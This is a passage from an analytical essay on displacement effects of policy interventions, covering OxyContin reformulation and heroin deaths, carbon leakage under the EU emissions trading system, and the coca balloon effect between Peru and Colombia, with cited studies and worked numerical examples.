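One possible separate cause is unemployment, which rose in Britain between 1962 and 1971 and would be expected to raise suicide. In *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, Kreitman and Platt found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicide by methods other than gas from 1955 to 1980. If unemployment was raising suicide, some of the increase in other methods would have happened even if gas had stayed toxic, so the simple before-and-after comparison overstates switching and understates the lives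 saved. The correlation is fairly weak evidence, because two series that both rise over 25 years will correlate strongly even if they are unconnected. Kreitman and Platt also thought the link was complex and largely indirect.

### OxyContin and heroin

In 1996 Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a pill that released a large dose of the opioid painkiller oxycodone over 12 hours. Users soon found that crushing it released the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the company replaced the pill with one that was hard to crush or dissolve. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, but the American death rate from heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 over the same period.

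The timing alone doesn't establish that one caused the other, because governments were changing many opioid policies at that time. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, therefore compared states. The new pill was the same everywhere, but it should have mattered more where more people had misused the old one. In surveys from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Alpert and colleagues estimated:

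heroin death rate in state s and year t = αₛ + γₜ + δₜ × (earlier OxyContin misuse in state s) + error

The term αₛ controls for permanent differences between states, and γₜ controls for whatever affected the whole country in a given year, such as a national fall in heroin prices. The term δₜ measures the extra change in heroin deaths in states with more OxyContin misuse. It stayed close to zero in every year before the reformulation and then rose sharply from 2011.

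By 2013, each additional percentage point of OxyContin misuse in a state before the reformulation was associated with a 0.8-point fall in that misuse and about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. That is 3.1 heroin deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point of misuse that the new pill removed. If the relationship holds nationwide, the reformulation explains as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013, but that figure requires extrapolating to a state with no OxyContin misuse, and none existed.

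Alpert and colleagues also checked whether opioid policy in general might explain the pattern. After they controlled for OxyContin misuse, earlier misuse of painkillers as a whole did not predict a rise in heroin deaths. Excluding Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely, made little difference to the results.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked more closely at the timing. They fitted separate curves to the data before and after each possible turning point from 2009 to 2011, and picked the date when the two curves differed most. For oxycodone prescriptions this was August 2010, the month of the reformulation, and for heroin deaths it was September. Shipments of the seven other opioids the government tracked showed no significant downturn in the third quarter of 2010.

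They then grouped states by how much oxycodone they had received and by their earlier rate of heroin deaths, a rough measure of how easy heroin was to buy. Heroin deaths accelerated most where both were high. Nationally, Evans and colleagues found no detectable fall in the combined death rate from heroin and other opioids, and concluded that each prevented opioid death was replaced by a heroin death. Their test could not rule out one-for-one replacement, but it did not prove it either. Alpert and colleagues also found no net reduction in overdose deaths, with wide margins of error.

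### How a minority of users can cancel the gain

Heroin deaths could offset the benefit even though most people who misused painkillers never took heroin. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.15% of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. The relative severity of heroin use, measured in deaths, is therefore about 3.3.

Suppose 1,000 people stop misusing painkillers. At a death rate of 0.15%, this prevents 1.5 deaths a year. The net result depends on how many of them start using heroin:

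| Number who switch to heroin | Heroin deaths added per year | Net deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 230 | 1.15 | 0.35 |
| 300 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 500 | 2.5 | −1.0 |

The whole benefit is gone once 30% switch, even though there would still be 700 fewer drug users. An evaluation that counted only users would show a clear success. Evans and colleagues think the total number of people abusing opioids or heroin probably fell, while the number of deaths did not.

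Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment programmes, which corresponds to the second row of the table. A third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that group, or about 23% of the whole sample, had switched to heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped abusing drugs altogether. People in treatment are probably heavier users than most, so the share of all users who switched to heroin may have been lower.

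The state comparison, however, implies more deaths than the table does. One percentage point of the population is 1,000 people in every 100,000, so the estimate of 3.1 means about three additional heroin deaths a year for every 1,000 people who stopped misusing OxyContin. At an annual death rate of 0.5%, 620 of those 1,000 people would have had to switch to heroin, which seems too many. It is more likely that the people who switched faced a higher risk than the average heroin user, perhaps because they were new to a drug of unknown strength, or that the surveys missed many of the heaviest OxyContin users.

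Alpert and colleagues could not tell whether a few people had switched to heroin and died at a high rate or many had switched and died at a lower one. Treatment records suggest more than a tiny number switched. In 2012, each additional percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse was associated with 51 more heroin treatment admissions and 1.7 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people.

### The longer run

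Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the state comparison to 2017 and found that the harm grew over time. They estimate that the reformulation raised the national overdose death rate by 1.7 per 100,000 in 2013 and by 11.6 in 2017, when it more than doubled the rate they would otherwise have expected. Supporters of the new pill could reasonably have predicted the opposite, with the worst harm in the first few years, as people already dependent on opioids looked for a replacement, and deaths eventually falling because fewer people became dependent.

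They attribute this to a change in the drug market. Former OxyContin users increased demand for heroin, and from about 2013 suppliers met part of that demand with fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid that is cheap to mix into other drugs. The relative severity of the substitute therefore rose after people had already switched. In the simple calculation above, a substitute ten times as deadly as painkillers would cancel the gain if only 10% of users moved to it.

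Some of the harm also seems to have reached people who had never misused OxyContin. Cocaine deaths rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common, but only after a delay, and nearly all of the difference came from deaths that also involved synthetic opioids. Powell and Pacula suspect that sellers were mixing fentanyl into cocaine. An intervention against one drug made another more dangerous, which is roughly the reverse of a diffusion of benefits.

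They also did not find a fall in new addiction. First-time admissions for heroin treatment rose in the more exposed states, but admissions are an imperfect measure of new addiction because they also depend on how many treatment places exist and who seeks them.

The 2017 figure is much less certain than the earlier ones. It again relies on a hypothetical country with no OxyContin misuse, and implies that overdose deaths there would have fallen after 2010, a result that Powell and Pacula concede may come from extrapolating too far. By 2017, states had also had more time to diverge for other reasons. If fentanyl sellers happened to start in places with high OxyContin misuse, the method would attribute the resulting deaths to the pill.

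### Doubts about the OxyContin explanation

Some researchers think the reformulation gets too much of the blame. Compton and colleagues argued in 2016 that heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths rose slightly from 2007, but reply that this rise cannot explain the abrupt change in 2010.

A more serious objection is that OxyContin users had other painkillers to turn to. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* that most opioid tablets shipped to West Virginia were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone, which remained easy to misuse. Total shipments to the state peaked in the third quarter of 2011, a year after the reformulation. A statistical model that placed the turning point in overdose deaths shortly after that peak fitted the data better than one that placed it shortly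 after the reformulation. They also cite Zhang and Guth, who found that most OxyContin users moved to generic oxycodone, and that deaths from illicit opioids began to climb nearly two years later.

The West Virginia result is suggestive, but it comes from one state and the difference in fit was modest. The model also tracked the share of opioid deaths that involved illicit drugs, which can rise simply because deaths from prescription drugs fall. Zhang and Guth's account is harder to reconcile with the national data, in which oxycodone shipments of all kinds stopped rising in the quarter of the reformulation and heroin deaths began to rise a month later. Both accounts could be partly true, with some users going straight to heroin and others switching to generic pills first.

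The closure of the Florida clinics is another possible cause. Many of their customers came from other states, and Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths rose 4.5-fold in the states whose residents were most likely to have used the clinics and 3.5-fold elsewhere. They estimated that the closures accounted for no more than a quarter of the increase in the first group. Most of the closures also came after the turning point.

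In 2020 an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed the evidence on the new pill. The Hospitalist (2020) reported that most members thought it had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting of OxyContin but not opioid abuse or overdoses overall. The agency's own reviewers, quoted in Worst Pills, Best Pills, found it "unclear" whether the change had any net public health benefit.

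So the evidence that reformulating OxyContin failed to reduce total deaths is stronger than the evidence on how many heroin deaths it caused. The dispute is also mostly about which restriction on prescription opioids led people to switch to illicit drugs. If Lundstrom and colleagues are right, people still switched, but because of a broader fall in the supply of prescription opioids.

### Why the outcomes differed

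The motives differed in strength and especially in how long they lasted. A suicidal crisis can pass in hours, but opioid dependence renews the motive every day, and stopping causes withdrawal. An OxyContin user who didn't find a substitute on the first day still had reason to keep looking. Alpert and colleagues argue that treating addiction may do more than restricting a single drug, because treatment reduces the demand that would otherwise shift to other drugs.

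The substitutes also differed in how closely they resembled the original. Heroin affects the body much as oxycodone does, and that effect was what mattered most to dependent users. Its illegality put many people off, but it had become cheap and easy to find. Evans and colleagues report that a pure gram of heroin cost more than $3,000 in 1981 and less than $500 in 2012, and that Mexican suppliers had built delivery networks in suburbs and rural areas. British household gas had no equally convenient replacement.

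In the American case, the greater danger of the substitute multiplied the effect of switching. In Britain, each suicide displaced to another method cancelled only one prevented gas suicide, because the two deaths are equal losses. An OxyContin user who moved to heroin faced about three times the average risk of death, and later considerably more.

We can't tell from two cases that differ in all these ways how much each difference mattered. The American data does allow a comparison on access to a substitute. After the reformulation, the combined death rate from opioids and heroin grew more slowly in states that had received a lot of oxycodone but had little heroin, while its growth did not slow in states with plenty of both. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and the pill can't explain it because it was the same in both.

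## Carbon leakage: emissions that move through trade, prices and caps

Carbon emissions can move abroad without anyone looking for a substitute, because customers, investors and fuel markets respond to prices. In the OxyContin case, harm could move only once a user who gave up the drug found a heroin dealer.

Most of the evidence comes from the European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005. The EU caps the total emissions of power stations, heavy industry and some flights, and issues one permit for each ton under the cap. Companies must hand in a permit for every ton they emit and can trade permits with one another, which puts a price on carbon. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system covers more than 12,000 plants and about 45% of EU emissions, or 5% of the world's. Other governments have copied the idea.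 *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) counts 38 systems in operation in 2025, covering about 23% of global greenhouse gas emissions.

### How emissions cross a border

Competition is the most familiar channel. A carbon price makes European steel more expensive but leaves foreign mills' costs unchanged, so some customers switch to foreign steel. European mills then produce less and foreign mills produce more, possibly burning more coal per ton.

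Investment responds more slowly to a carbon price. The owner of a blast furnace has already paid for it and may keep it running at a carbon price that would rule out building a new one. When the furnace wears out, its replacement may be built abroad. An evaluation that covers only the first few years could miss this, even though the new plant may run for decades.

Fuel markets can shift emissions even between countries that don't compete in any industry. When one region burns less coal, oil or gas, the world price falls and everyone else buys more. If the region is a small part of the world market, this part of the leakage rate is roughly

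d ÷ (s + d)

where d is the percentage by which buyers elsewhere increase their use when the price falls by 1%, and s is the percentage by which producers cut their output. With d at 0.5 and s at 1.5, a quarter of the fuel that the region saves goes up in smoke elsewhere. If producers sold the same amount at any price, all of it would. Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz (2024), in *The European Union's CBAM*, note that some research considers this the most important channel. It is also the hardest to block, since nobody involved is evading anything.

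### A worked leakage rate

Suppose a region's mills make 100 tons of steel and emit two tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel, or 200 tons in all. After the region introduces a carbon price, the mills install better equipment and emit 1.6 tons per ton of steel. They also lose some customers and make 90 tons of steel, so their emissions fall by 56 tons, to 144.

Foreign mills replace five of the ten lost tons of steel, and customers do without the rest. The foreign mills emit 2.4 tons for each ton of steel, which adds 12 tons. Assume that cheaper fuel adds another 10% of the region's cut, or 5.6 tons. Emissions abroad rise by 17.6 tons, and the leakage rate is 17.6 ÷ 56, or about 31%. The rate would be very different if the mills had responded in only one of these ways:

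| Response of the region's mills | Cut in the region (tons) | Rise abroad (tons) | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better equipment and lost sales | 56 | 17.6 | 31% |
| Lost sales only | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Better equipment only | 40 | 4 | 10% |

If foreign mills had replaced all ten tons in the second case, emissions abroad would have risen by 26 tons and the leakage rate would have been 130%, mainly because foreign mills emit more per ton of steel.

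### The waterbed effect

The waterbed effect moves emissions within the regulated area. Suppose a cap allows 1,000 tons, companies use every permit, and one government shuts a coal plant that emitted 100 tons. The owner no longer needs the plant's 100 permits, so the price falls a little, and other companies buy the permits and emit the 100 tons instead. Total emissions stay at 1,000 tons, so the displacement rate is 100%, whatever the other companies' motives.

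This happens only if permits are scarce. *The case for a Carbon Border Adjustment* (Cameron and Baudry, 2022) cites an EU estimate that emissions in 2005 were 2 billion tons, while governments had handed out permits for an average of 2.2 billion a year. Permits from that first phase were almost worthless by the end of 2007, so a plant that closed then would have left more of them unused.

Since 2008 companies have been able to save permits from one phase for the next, and a large surplus built up after the financial crisis. The EU responded with a Market Stability Reserve, meant to absorb surplus permits and keep the price from falling too low (Böning, Di Nino and Folger, 2023, *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU, a lesson learned*). From 2019, whenever companies held more than 833 million unused permits, the reserve took 24% of that surplus out of later auctions. A 2018 reform added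 that from 2023 the EU would cancel permits in the reserve above a set limit.

The economist Grischa Perino pointed out in 2018 that cancelling permits temporarily weakens the waterbed effect. If the coal plant's 100 permits stay in the surplus, 24 go into the reserve in the first year, 24% of the remaining 76 in the second, and so on. After three years the reserve has taken about 56. If the EU cancels these, closing the plant has cut total emissions by 56 tons, and the displacement rate is 44% instead of 100%. Closing a plant after the surplus has fallen below the threshold brings no such cut.

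Knut Einar Rosendahl replied in 2019 that advance notice can reverse the result. If a government announces that it will close its coal plants in ten years, companies expect permits to be cheap by then and have less reason to save them now. They emit more today, the surplus shrinks, and the EU cancels fewer permits. Total emissions over the life of the system can then be higher than if the government had done nothing. This depends on companies planning far ahead, which is plausible. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, cites evidence that market participants have moved from short-term thinking towards forward planning.

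According to the consultancy Frontier Economics (2026), the EU's emissions trading system has now largely absorbed its surplus of permits, so permits that a plant frees today are more likely than before to end up with another emitter. A government that closes a coal plant can prevent this by cancelling a matching number of permits from its own auctions, which EU law has allowed since the 2018 reform.

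### What the models forecast

Economists usually forecast leakage with computer models of trade and energy use. Many are general equilibrium models, which represent a whole economy and adjust prices until supply equals demand in every market. In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Without measures to prevent leakage, the leakage rate was typically between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%. Chen and colleagues also pooled 25 studies, all on emissions trading, and found rates from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%.

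The higher mean is not a sign that leakage has become worse, because many of the models in the newer review cover only the energy sector or a few heavy industries. The general equilibrium models in that review gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than the others. Earlier reviews, including Branger and Quirion's, found the opposite, so this pattern also depends on which studies a review includes. Chen and colleagues describe their mean as illustrative and warn against applying it to other systems.

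The size of the regulated area matters more consistently. The forecast leakage rate falls by about 4.7 percentage points for every additional 10% of global emissions that a policy covers. This makes sense, because emissions have fewer unregulated places to move to. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage from the EU through competition drops from 28% to 3% if China joins.

Böning and colleagues report an official estimate of around 8% leakage from the EU's policy, most of it from cheaper fuel rather than lost industry. If that is right, the political debate focuses mainly on the smaller source of leakage.

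### What happened to trade and production

Studies done after the fact rarely produce a leakage rate, because researchers can't observe how much coal the rest of the world would have burned without the EU's policy. They can observe imports, foreign subsidiaries and factory emissions, so they mostly test whether regulated companies shifted production.

Colmer and colleagues used a sample of 4,201 French manufacturers, 252 of them regulated by the EU's emissions trading system. They matched regulated firms to unregulated ones that had looked similar beforehand and compared how each group changed. The regulated firms' emissions fell by 14% relative to the others in 2005–2007 and by 16% in 2008–2012. Their employment and value added (revenue minus the cost of materials) did not detectably fall, though both should have fallen if foreign rivals had taken their customers.

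The firms could still have bought carbon-intensive parts abroad instead of making them. Their imports rose by an estimated 4.5% in the second period, well within the range of chance. Even a rise of 18.6%, the top of that range, would explain at most about a tenth of the fall in emissions per euro of value added. The firms instead spent more on cleaner production equipment, such as efficient boilers, like the mills in the last row of the table above.

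The result is persuasive about outsourcing by these firms, but its upper limit on the contribution of imports rests on a simple correlation between imports and emissions. The fall in emissions was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a much smaller sample of very closely matched firms. Colmer and colleagues estimate that the policy cut emissions from the regulated firms by 5.4 million tons, but because of the waterbed effect, another European company could use the permits these firms saved wherever permits were scarce. The fall in the EU's total therefore depended on how tight the cap was.

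Other studies of trade mostly agree. Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three of these studies and found no significant effect on international trade in goods. They also found no significant shift of emissions between regulated and unregulated parts of the same company, except in China.

Böning and colleagues, writing for the European Central Bank, do find leakage in data on 34 sectors in 44 countries and regions from 2000 to 2016. They use a triple difference to test whether emissions changed more after 2005 in the industries that the EU regulates than in others, and more in the EU than elsewhere. By this measure, the policy cut emissions in the EU's regulated industries by about 6%. Emissions from the same industries outside the EU rose by about 5% relative to other industries, which the researchers interpret as leakage that more than offset the EU's cut.

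That interpretation is weak. The triple difference estimates the EU's cut by subtracting changes in the same industries worldwide, and those changes include the supposed leakage. The design also does not separate the EU's policy from other reasons for making more steel, cement and electricity, such as rapid growth in Asia. Mehling and colleagues attribute the relocation of industry that did occur more to cheap labour and energy than to climate policy.

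The estimate is also suspiciously large. Böning and colleagues put the EU's share of global emissions at under 8%. Even if its share of these industries were twice that, a 5% rise outside the EU would be more than four times as large in tons as a 6% cut inside it. Displacement alone can hardly account for such a rise, just as it can hardly account for the apparent nine crimes displaced for every one prevented in Bogotá.

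*Carbon leakage through supply chain adjustments* (Wang, 2025) offers better evidence that some production moved. Wang measured sudden changes in the permit price around EU policy announcements, which are less likely to reflect the state of the economy than the price itself. After an announcement that tightened policy, carbon-intensive goods from eight emerging economies made up a larger share of European industry's inputs. The increase peaked at about 0.2 percentage points after two years and then disappeared. The share itself ranged from about 4.5% to 6% over the two decades she studied. This shows that buyers switched suppliers for a time, but Wang did not measure emissions, so it does not show how much carbon moved.

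### Where the new factories went

Investment shows clearer signs of leakage. Chen and colleagues pooled 25 estimates from four studies, which together point to a significant shift towards places without a carbon price. But some of these studies count only the number of foreign subsidiaries, so a new sales office has the same weight as a new cement works.

D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025), in *Environmental policy and investment location*, estimated how a country's carbon price affects the chance that a firm will build there. Their data cover new plants that manufacturers and energy producers in the EU emissions trading system built in 2005–2012 (described in the working-paper version, D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2022). The researchers first worked out how much each firm's output depended on energy, then compared the profits it could expect from building in different countries.

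Carbon prices discouraged investment, especially by more polluting firms, but the total amount that went elsewhere was small. The effect disappeared when the researchers treated all firms in an industry as alike, which could explain why some earlier studies missed it.

A small shift in investment could still move a lot of carbon, because the same investment could produce up to 15 times the emissions in a country with no carbon price and cheap coal and oil. If the few plants that moved were among the dirtiest, the leakage rate in tons could be much higher than the share of investment that moved.

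The industries with the highest emissions are often the hardest to move. A study of German multinationals found that the great majority did not increase their investment outside the EU, and that the effect was particularly small in energy-intensive sectors. Nicolas Koch, one of the researchers, told Clean Energy Wire that this was plausible because such plants need a lot of capital and are expensive to relocate. The firms that did invest more abroad were mostly in lighter industries. This is consistent with D'Arcangelo and Galeotti's result if heavy industry as a whole tends to stay put but the dirtier firms within each industry are more likely to leave.

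### Electricity across state lines

Power stations can't move either, but their customers can switch supplier instantly. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative caps emissions from power stations in a group of north-eastern US states. Neighbouring states without a cap can sell these states electricity over existing lines, often from plants with spare capacity.

Chen and colleagues pooled 60 estimates from four American studies of such trade. Coal-fired generation outside the regulated states rose by a small but statistically significant amount. The estimated increase for other generation was about eight times as large but much less certain, and the overall average was not significant. Three of the studies found that power from efficient gas plants nearby had replaced coal power in the regulated states. Gas was also becoming cheaper in those years, which would have encouraged the same switch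 without any policy.

A coal plant emits roughly a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and an efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tons. If a regulated state closes a coal plant and imports all the missing power from gas plants, every unit of generation has moved, but the leakage rate is only about 40%. One model of California's carbon market gives a similar figure, 45%, and a model of coal and gas use gives 42%. In the second case, however, total leakage could exceed 100%, because the United States exported some of the coal that its own power stations no longer used, and gas production rose.

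These results are consistent with the heroin figures, where access to a substitute also mattered. Electricity from the next state is identical to local electricity and available at once. Chen and colleagues think this kind of leakage is less likely in China, where regulated monopolies run transmission and distribution.

### Would leakage stay low under stricter policy?

Mehling and colleagues say that little leakage has been measured in Europe because of low carbon prices and protection for industry. If so, the reassuring studies may show only that a weak policy causes little leakage. The permit price briefly exceeded €30 in the first phase, then collapsed, and for most of 2009–2012 it was between €8 and €15. Cameron and Baudry report that governments gave away 95% of permits in the first phase and 90% in the second, and that companies could use cheap credits from projects in developing countries.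 By 2021 the price was around $80, twelve times the 2016 level according to Böning and colleagues.

The argument about free permits is only partly right. A company that produces less can sell the permits it doesn't need, so each permit it uses costs it the sale price. Free permits based on past emissions should therefore do little to stop a company from losing sales to foreign rivals. They could well stop it from closing a plant, if closing would end its free permits. In theory, then, the early free permits explain low leakage of investment better than low leakage of trade.

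Low prices don't fully explain the results either. Prices were high enough for the French manufacturers to cut their emissions by about 15%, which they did with new equipment instead of outsourcing. In China, researchers found investment leakage within about three years of the start of regional pilot markets, even though permits cost only about $5 a ton. The pilots covered only some regions, so a company could avoid them without leaving the country.

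Chen and colleagues also found that models with higher carbon prices do not forecast higher leakage rates. This is because the leakage rate is the ratio of the emissions that move to the emissions that companies cut, and a higher price increases both. A stricter policy could therefore leak more tons at the same rate.

Still, companies normally make the cheapest cuts first. A firm that bought a better boiler when carbon cost €15 a ton might have to rebuild or move its plant at €100. The measurements are good evidence against very high leakage of goods production at 2005–2012 prices, but a poor guide to what will happen at several times those prices without free permits.

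### Free permits and the border charge

According to the European Commission, the EU now calculates a factory's free permits by multiplying its output by a benchmark, the average emissions per ton of product at the cleanest 10% of plants in its sector. It no longer bases them on past emissions alone. Factories in sectors at high risk of leakage can receive the full amount. A sector qualifies if its trade intensity (roughly, how much of its market consists of imports and exports) multiplied by its emissions per euro of value added exceeds 0.2. The list for 2021–2030 has 63 sectors and covers about 94% of the industrial emissions in the system.

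Suppose a factory makes 1,000 tons of a product, emits 1.8 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of product and has a benchmark of 1.5. It needs 1,800 permits and gets 1,500 free. At €80 each, buying the other 300 costs €24 per ton of product, compared with €144 if it had to buy them all. It still has a reason to become cleaner, since every ton of emissions it avoids saves €80. But it has much less reason to cut production, so it loses fewer sales to foreign competitors.

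Free permits also give customers less reason to economise, because the product's price hardly reflects its carbon cost. They therefore reduce leakage partly by giving up some of the direct cut in emissions. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2022) note that European power companies have halved their emissions since 2005, while cement and steel makers, which got free permits for four-fifths of their emissions, have barely reduced them. Power is also easier to clean up, so free permits probably explain only part of the difference. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti conclude that the risk of losing investment does not by itself justify such generous compensation. According to E3G's *Maximising the investment power of the EU ETS*, free permits still cover 90% of the EU's industrial emissions.

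The EU is replacing free permits with its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. It applies to goods imported since January 2026. Importers must buy certificates at the EU permit price to cover the emissions from making these goods, although sales will not start until February 2027. They can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid in its own country. The charge starts low and rises as the EU phases out free permits for the same goods by the end of 2034.

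Once the charge applies in full, a foreign factory that emits 2.4 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of product will add €192 to the price of each ton it sells in the EU, at a permit price of €80. The European factory above will pay €144. The foreign producer will no longer gain from having no carbon price at home, and European customers will face the full carbon cost of what they buy. In Branger and Quirion's review, border charges lowered the mean forecast of leakage from 14% to 6%. Chen and colleagues also found a reduction of about eight percentage points. These are forecasts, and the charge is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

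Emissions can still leak in several ways. European exporters will lose their free permits, and the charge won't help them compete outside the EU. Most finished goods are exempt, so a manufacturer could import a machine instead of the steel to make it. Böning and colleagues cite an estimate that such leakage further along the supply chain could affect about 5% of manufacturing at a carbon price of €35 and 15% at €70. A foreign company with one clean plant and one dirty plant could also send the clean plant's output to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without changing its total emissions.

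Europe's carbon border charge doesn't reduce leakage through world fuel prices. Mehling and colleagues point out that the charge could increase this leakage, because the end of free permits should further reduce Europe's use of fossil fuels and make them cheaper for everyone else.

### When climate policy spreads

Mehling and colleagues report that some countries that sell to the EU have responded to the border charge by introducing carbon pricing sooner or extending it. The charge's designers did not officially intend this, but the researchers consider it more valuable than any effect the charge is likely to have on leakage.

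The incentive comes from the deduction for carbon prices paid abroad. If an exporter owes €80 a ton at the EU border and its own government introduces a carbon tax of €30, the EU charge falls to €50. The exporter pays the same total on its sales to Europe, but €30 of it now goes to its own government. The tax may also apply to factories that sell nothing to Europe, which a border charge cannot cover. Governments may have had other reasons to price carbon, so it is hard to know what they would have done without the EU's charge. A government could also tax only its exports to Europe, which would keep the revenue at home but do little for the climate.

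Cleaner technology can spread in the same way. A carbon price encourages companies to develop cheaper ways to cut emissions, and companies elsewhere may adopt them because they save money. Economists call a fall in emissions outside the regulated area negative leakage. It is the climate version of diffusion of benefits, and it explains how some models produce leakage rates below zero.

If policies or technology spread from Europe, even a small effect on emissions elsewhere could matter more than leakage. The EU produces about 8% of the world's emissions, so halving them would cut the global total by 4%. A leakage rate of 25% would undo a quarter of that cut, or 1% of the global total. A fall of slightly more than 1% in the rest of the world's emissions would make up the loss.

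Direct evidence is scarce. One study covered companies that had some buildings or factories under the carbon markets of Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama and others outside them. The companies cut emissions at both, presumably because they could use what they learned about saving energy in one place in the other. But none of the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed measured the spread of technology between countries, which can take many years. The usual methods also tend to miss it. If factories outside the EU adopt European technology, they become cleaner too, and a researcher who uses them as the comparison group will underestimate the policy's effect.

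## The balloon effect: drug supply that moves when enforcement squeezes it

Drug production can shift between countries when prices change, much as carbon emissions shift when fuel gets cheaper, but here sellers respond to the price instead of buyers. When a government destroys coca, the plant from which cocaine is made, coca gets more expensive and other farmers grow more of it. The evidence for this balloon effect is mixed, though many critics of the war on drugs take it for granted.

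### Why other growers replace lost supply

Most cocaine users keep buying when the price rises. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) cites an elasticity of demand of about −0.5, so a 1% rise in price cuts consumption by about 0.5%.

Suppose two regions grow coca, the first on 50,000 hectares and the second on 150,000. The first region's government destroys the whole crop and prevents replanting. Farmers in the second region plant 1% more coca for every 1% rise in its price. If farmers sold straight to users, the price would rise by 20%. Users would buy 10% less, and the second region would expand to 180,000 hectares. This expansion would replace 30,000 of the 50,000 lost hectares, a displacement rate of 60%.

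In reality, coca makes up only a small part of the street price. Friesendorf (2005), in *Squeezing the balloon?*, notes that most of the value is added in the countries where people use the drug, so traffickers can easily afford to pay farmers more. If coca accounts for 2% of the street price in the same example, the price of coca rises by about 33%, but the street price rises by only 0.7% and users buy 0.3% less. The second region expands to more than 199,000 hectares, and the displacement rate is about 99%.

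In general, the displacement rate is

s·B ÷ (s·B + d·T)

where T is the original area of coca, B is the area that enforcement leaves alone, s is the percentage by which the remaining growers expand when the price of coca rises by 1%, and d is the percentage by which sales fall. Because d is tiny at the farm, the result hardly depends on how eager the other growers are. If they responded only a tenth as strongly as in the example, they would still replace 88% of the lost coca, although its price would first have to roughly quadruple. The formula does assume that they have suitable land, enough time and no comparable enforcement of their own.

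*Balloon effects in coca crops in the Andean region (1990-2009)* (Raffo López, Castro and Díaz España, 2016) quotes a 2014 passage in which the drug policy researcher Peter Reuter states the balloon hypothesis in similar terms. The hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that tougher enforcement in one place moves the activity elsewhere, with only temporary inconvenience to those involved. The second is that in the long run users notice little change in price or availability, especially if the intervention is close to where the drug is produced. Most research on coca tests only the first claim.

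### The air bridge between Peru and Colombia

In the 1980s most of the world's coca grew in Peru and Bolivia, but Colombian traffickers turned most of it into cocaine. They flew in on small planes, bought coca paste (a half-processed form of the drug) and took it back to laboratories in Colombia. From the late 1980s the United States helped South American air forces intercept these flights. Planners hoped that farmers would stop growing coca if they lost their buyers.

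The campaign was sporadic until 1995, when the United States resumed large-scale sharing of radar information and Peru's air force forced down or shot down more planes. In Peru's main coca valley, the price of a kilo of leaves fell from $3 to $0.40 between January and September of that year. Pilots who had charged about $30,000 to fly a load to Colombia in 1994 were asking about $180,000 by 1997. Friesendorf gives these US government estimates of the area under coca:

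| Year | Peru (hectares) | Colombia (hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 115,300 | 50,900 |
| 1997 | 68,800 | 79,500 |
| 1998 | 51,000 | 101,800 |
| 1999 | 38,700 | 122,500 |
| 2000 | 34,100 | 136,200 |

Peru lost 81,200 hectares of coca in five years, and Colombia gained 85,300. The total for Peru, Colombia and Bolivia stayed close to 200,000 hectares from 1992 to 2002. Coca spread in Colombia even though the police there were spraying it with herbicide on an unprecedented scale.

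The air campaign made Peruvian coca harder to transport instead of destroying it, so the mechanism differed slightly from the one in the worked example. Coca in Peru became cheaper, but getting it to a Colombian laboratory cost more, which gave traffickers a reason to pay farmers nearer home. To adapt, some traffickers also smuggled by river, road or sea, or flew through Brazil, and Peruvians and Bolivians began to make more cocaine themselves.

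Several other things happened in Peru at the same time. A fungus appeared in 1991 and soon destroyed an estimated 30% of the coca in the main valley. The government defeated most of the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, and could then uproot coca without driving farmers to support the guerrillas. The economy improved, which made coffee and other legal crops more attractive. But Friesendorf points out that the fungus and eradication reduced the supply of coca and should therefore have raised its price. The price instead collapsed in 1995, which suggests that the buyers had gone.

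Interdiction may not have been the only reason they left. In 1995 the Colombian authorities also arrested the leaders of the Cali cartel, which was probably responsible for most of the smuggling flights. The smaller groups that took over often had no planes and needed coca from Colombia. Meanwhile, guerrillas and paramilitaries were gaining control of land where the government could do little to stop farmers growing coca. Colombia's coca crop had already expanded by 13,800 hectares between 1992 and 1995, before the air campaign became intense.

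One episode helps separate the effect of interdiction from that of the arrests. Peru suspended its shoot-down policy for more than a month from late November 1995, and smuggling flights reportedly rose sharply. This suggests that the policy had been deterring pilots, though nobody had a reliable count of flights. Friesendorf concludes that interdiction was necessary but not sufficient for displacement to take the form it did. He finds the balloon metaphor misleading because it implies a single cause.

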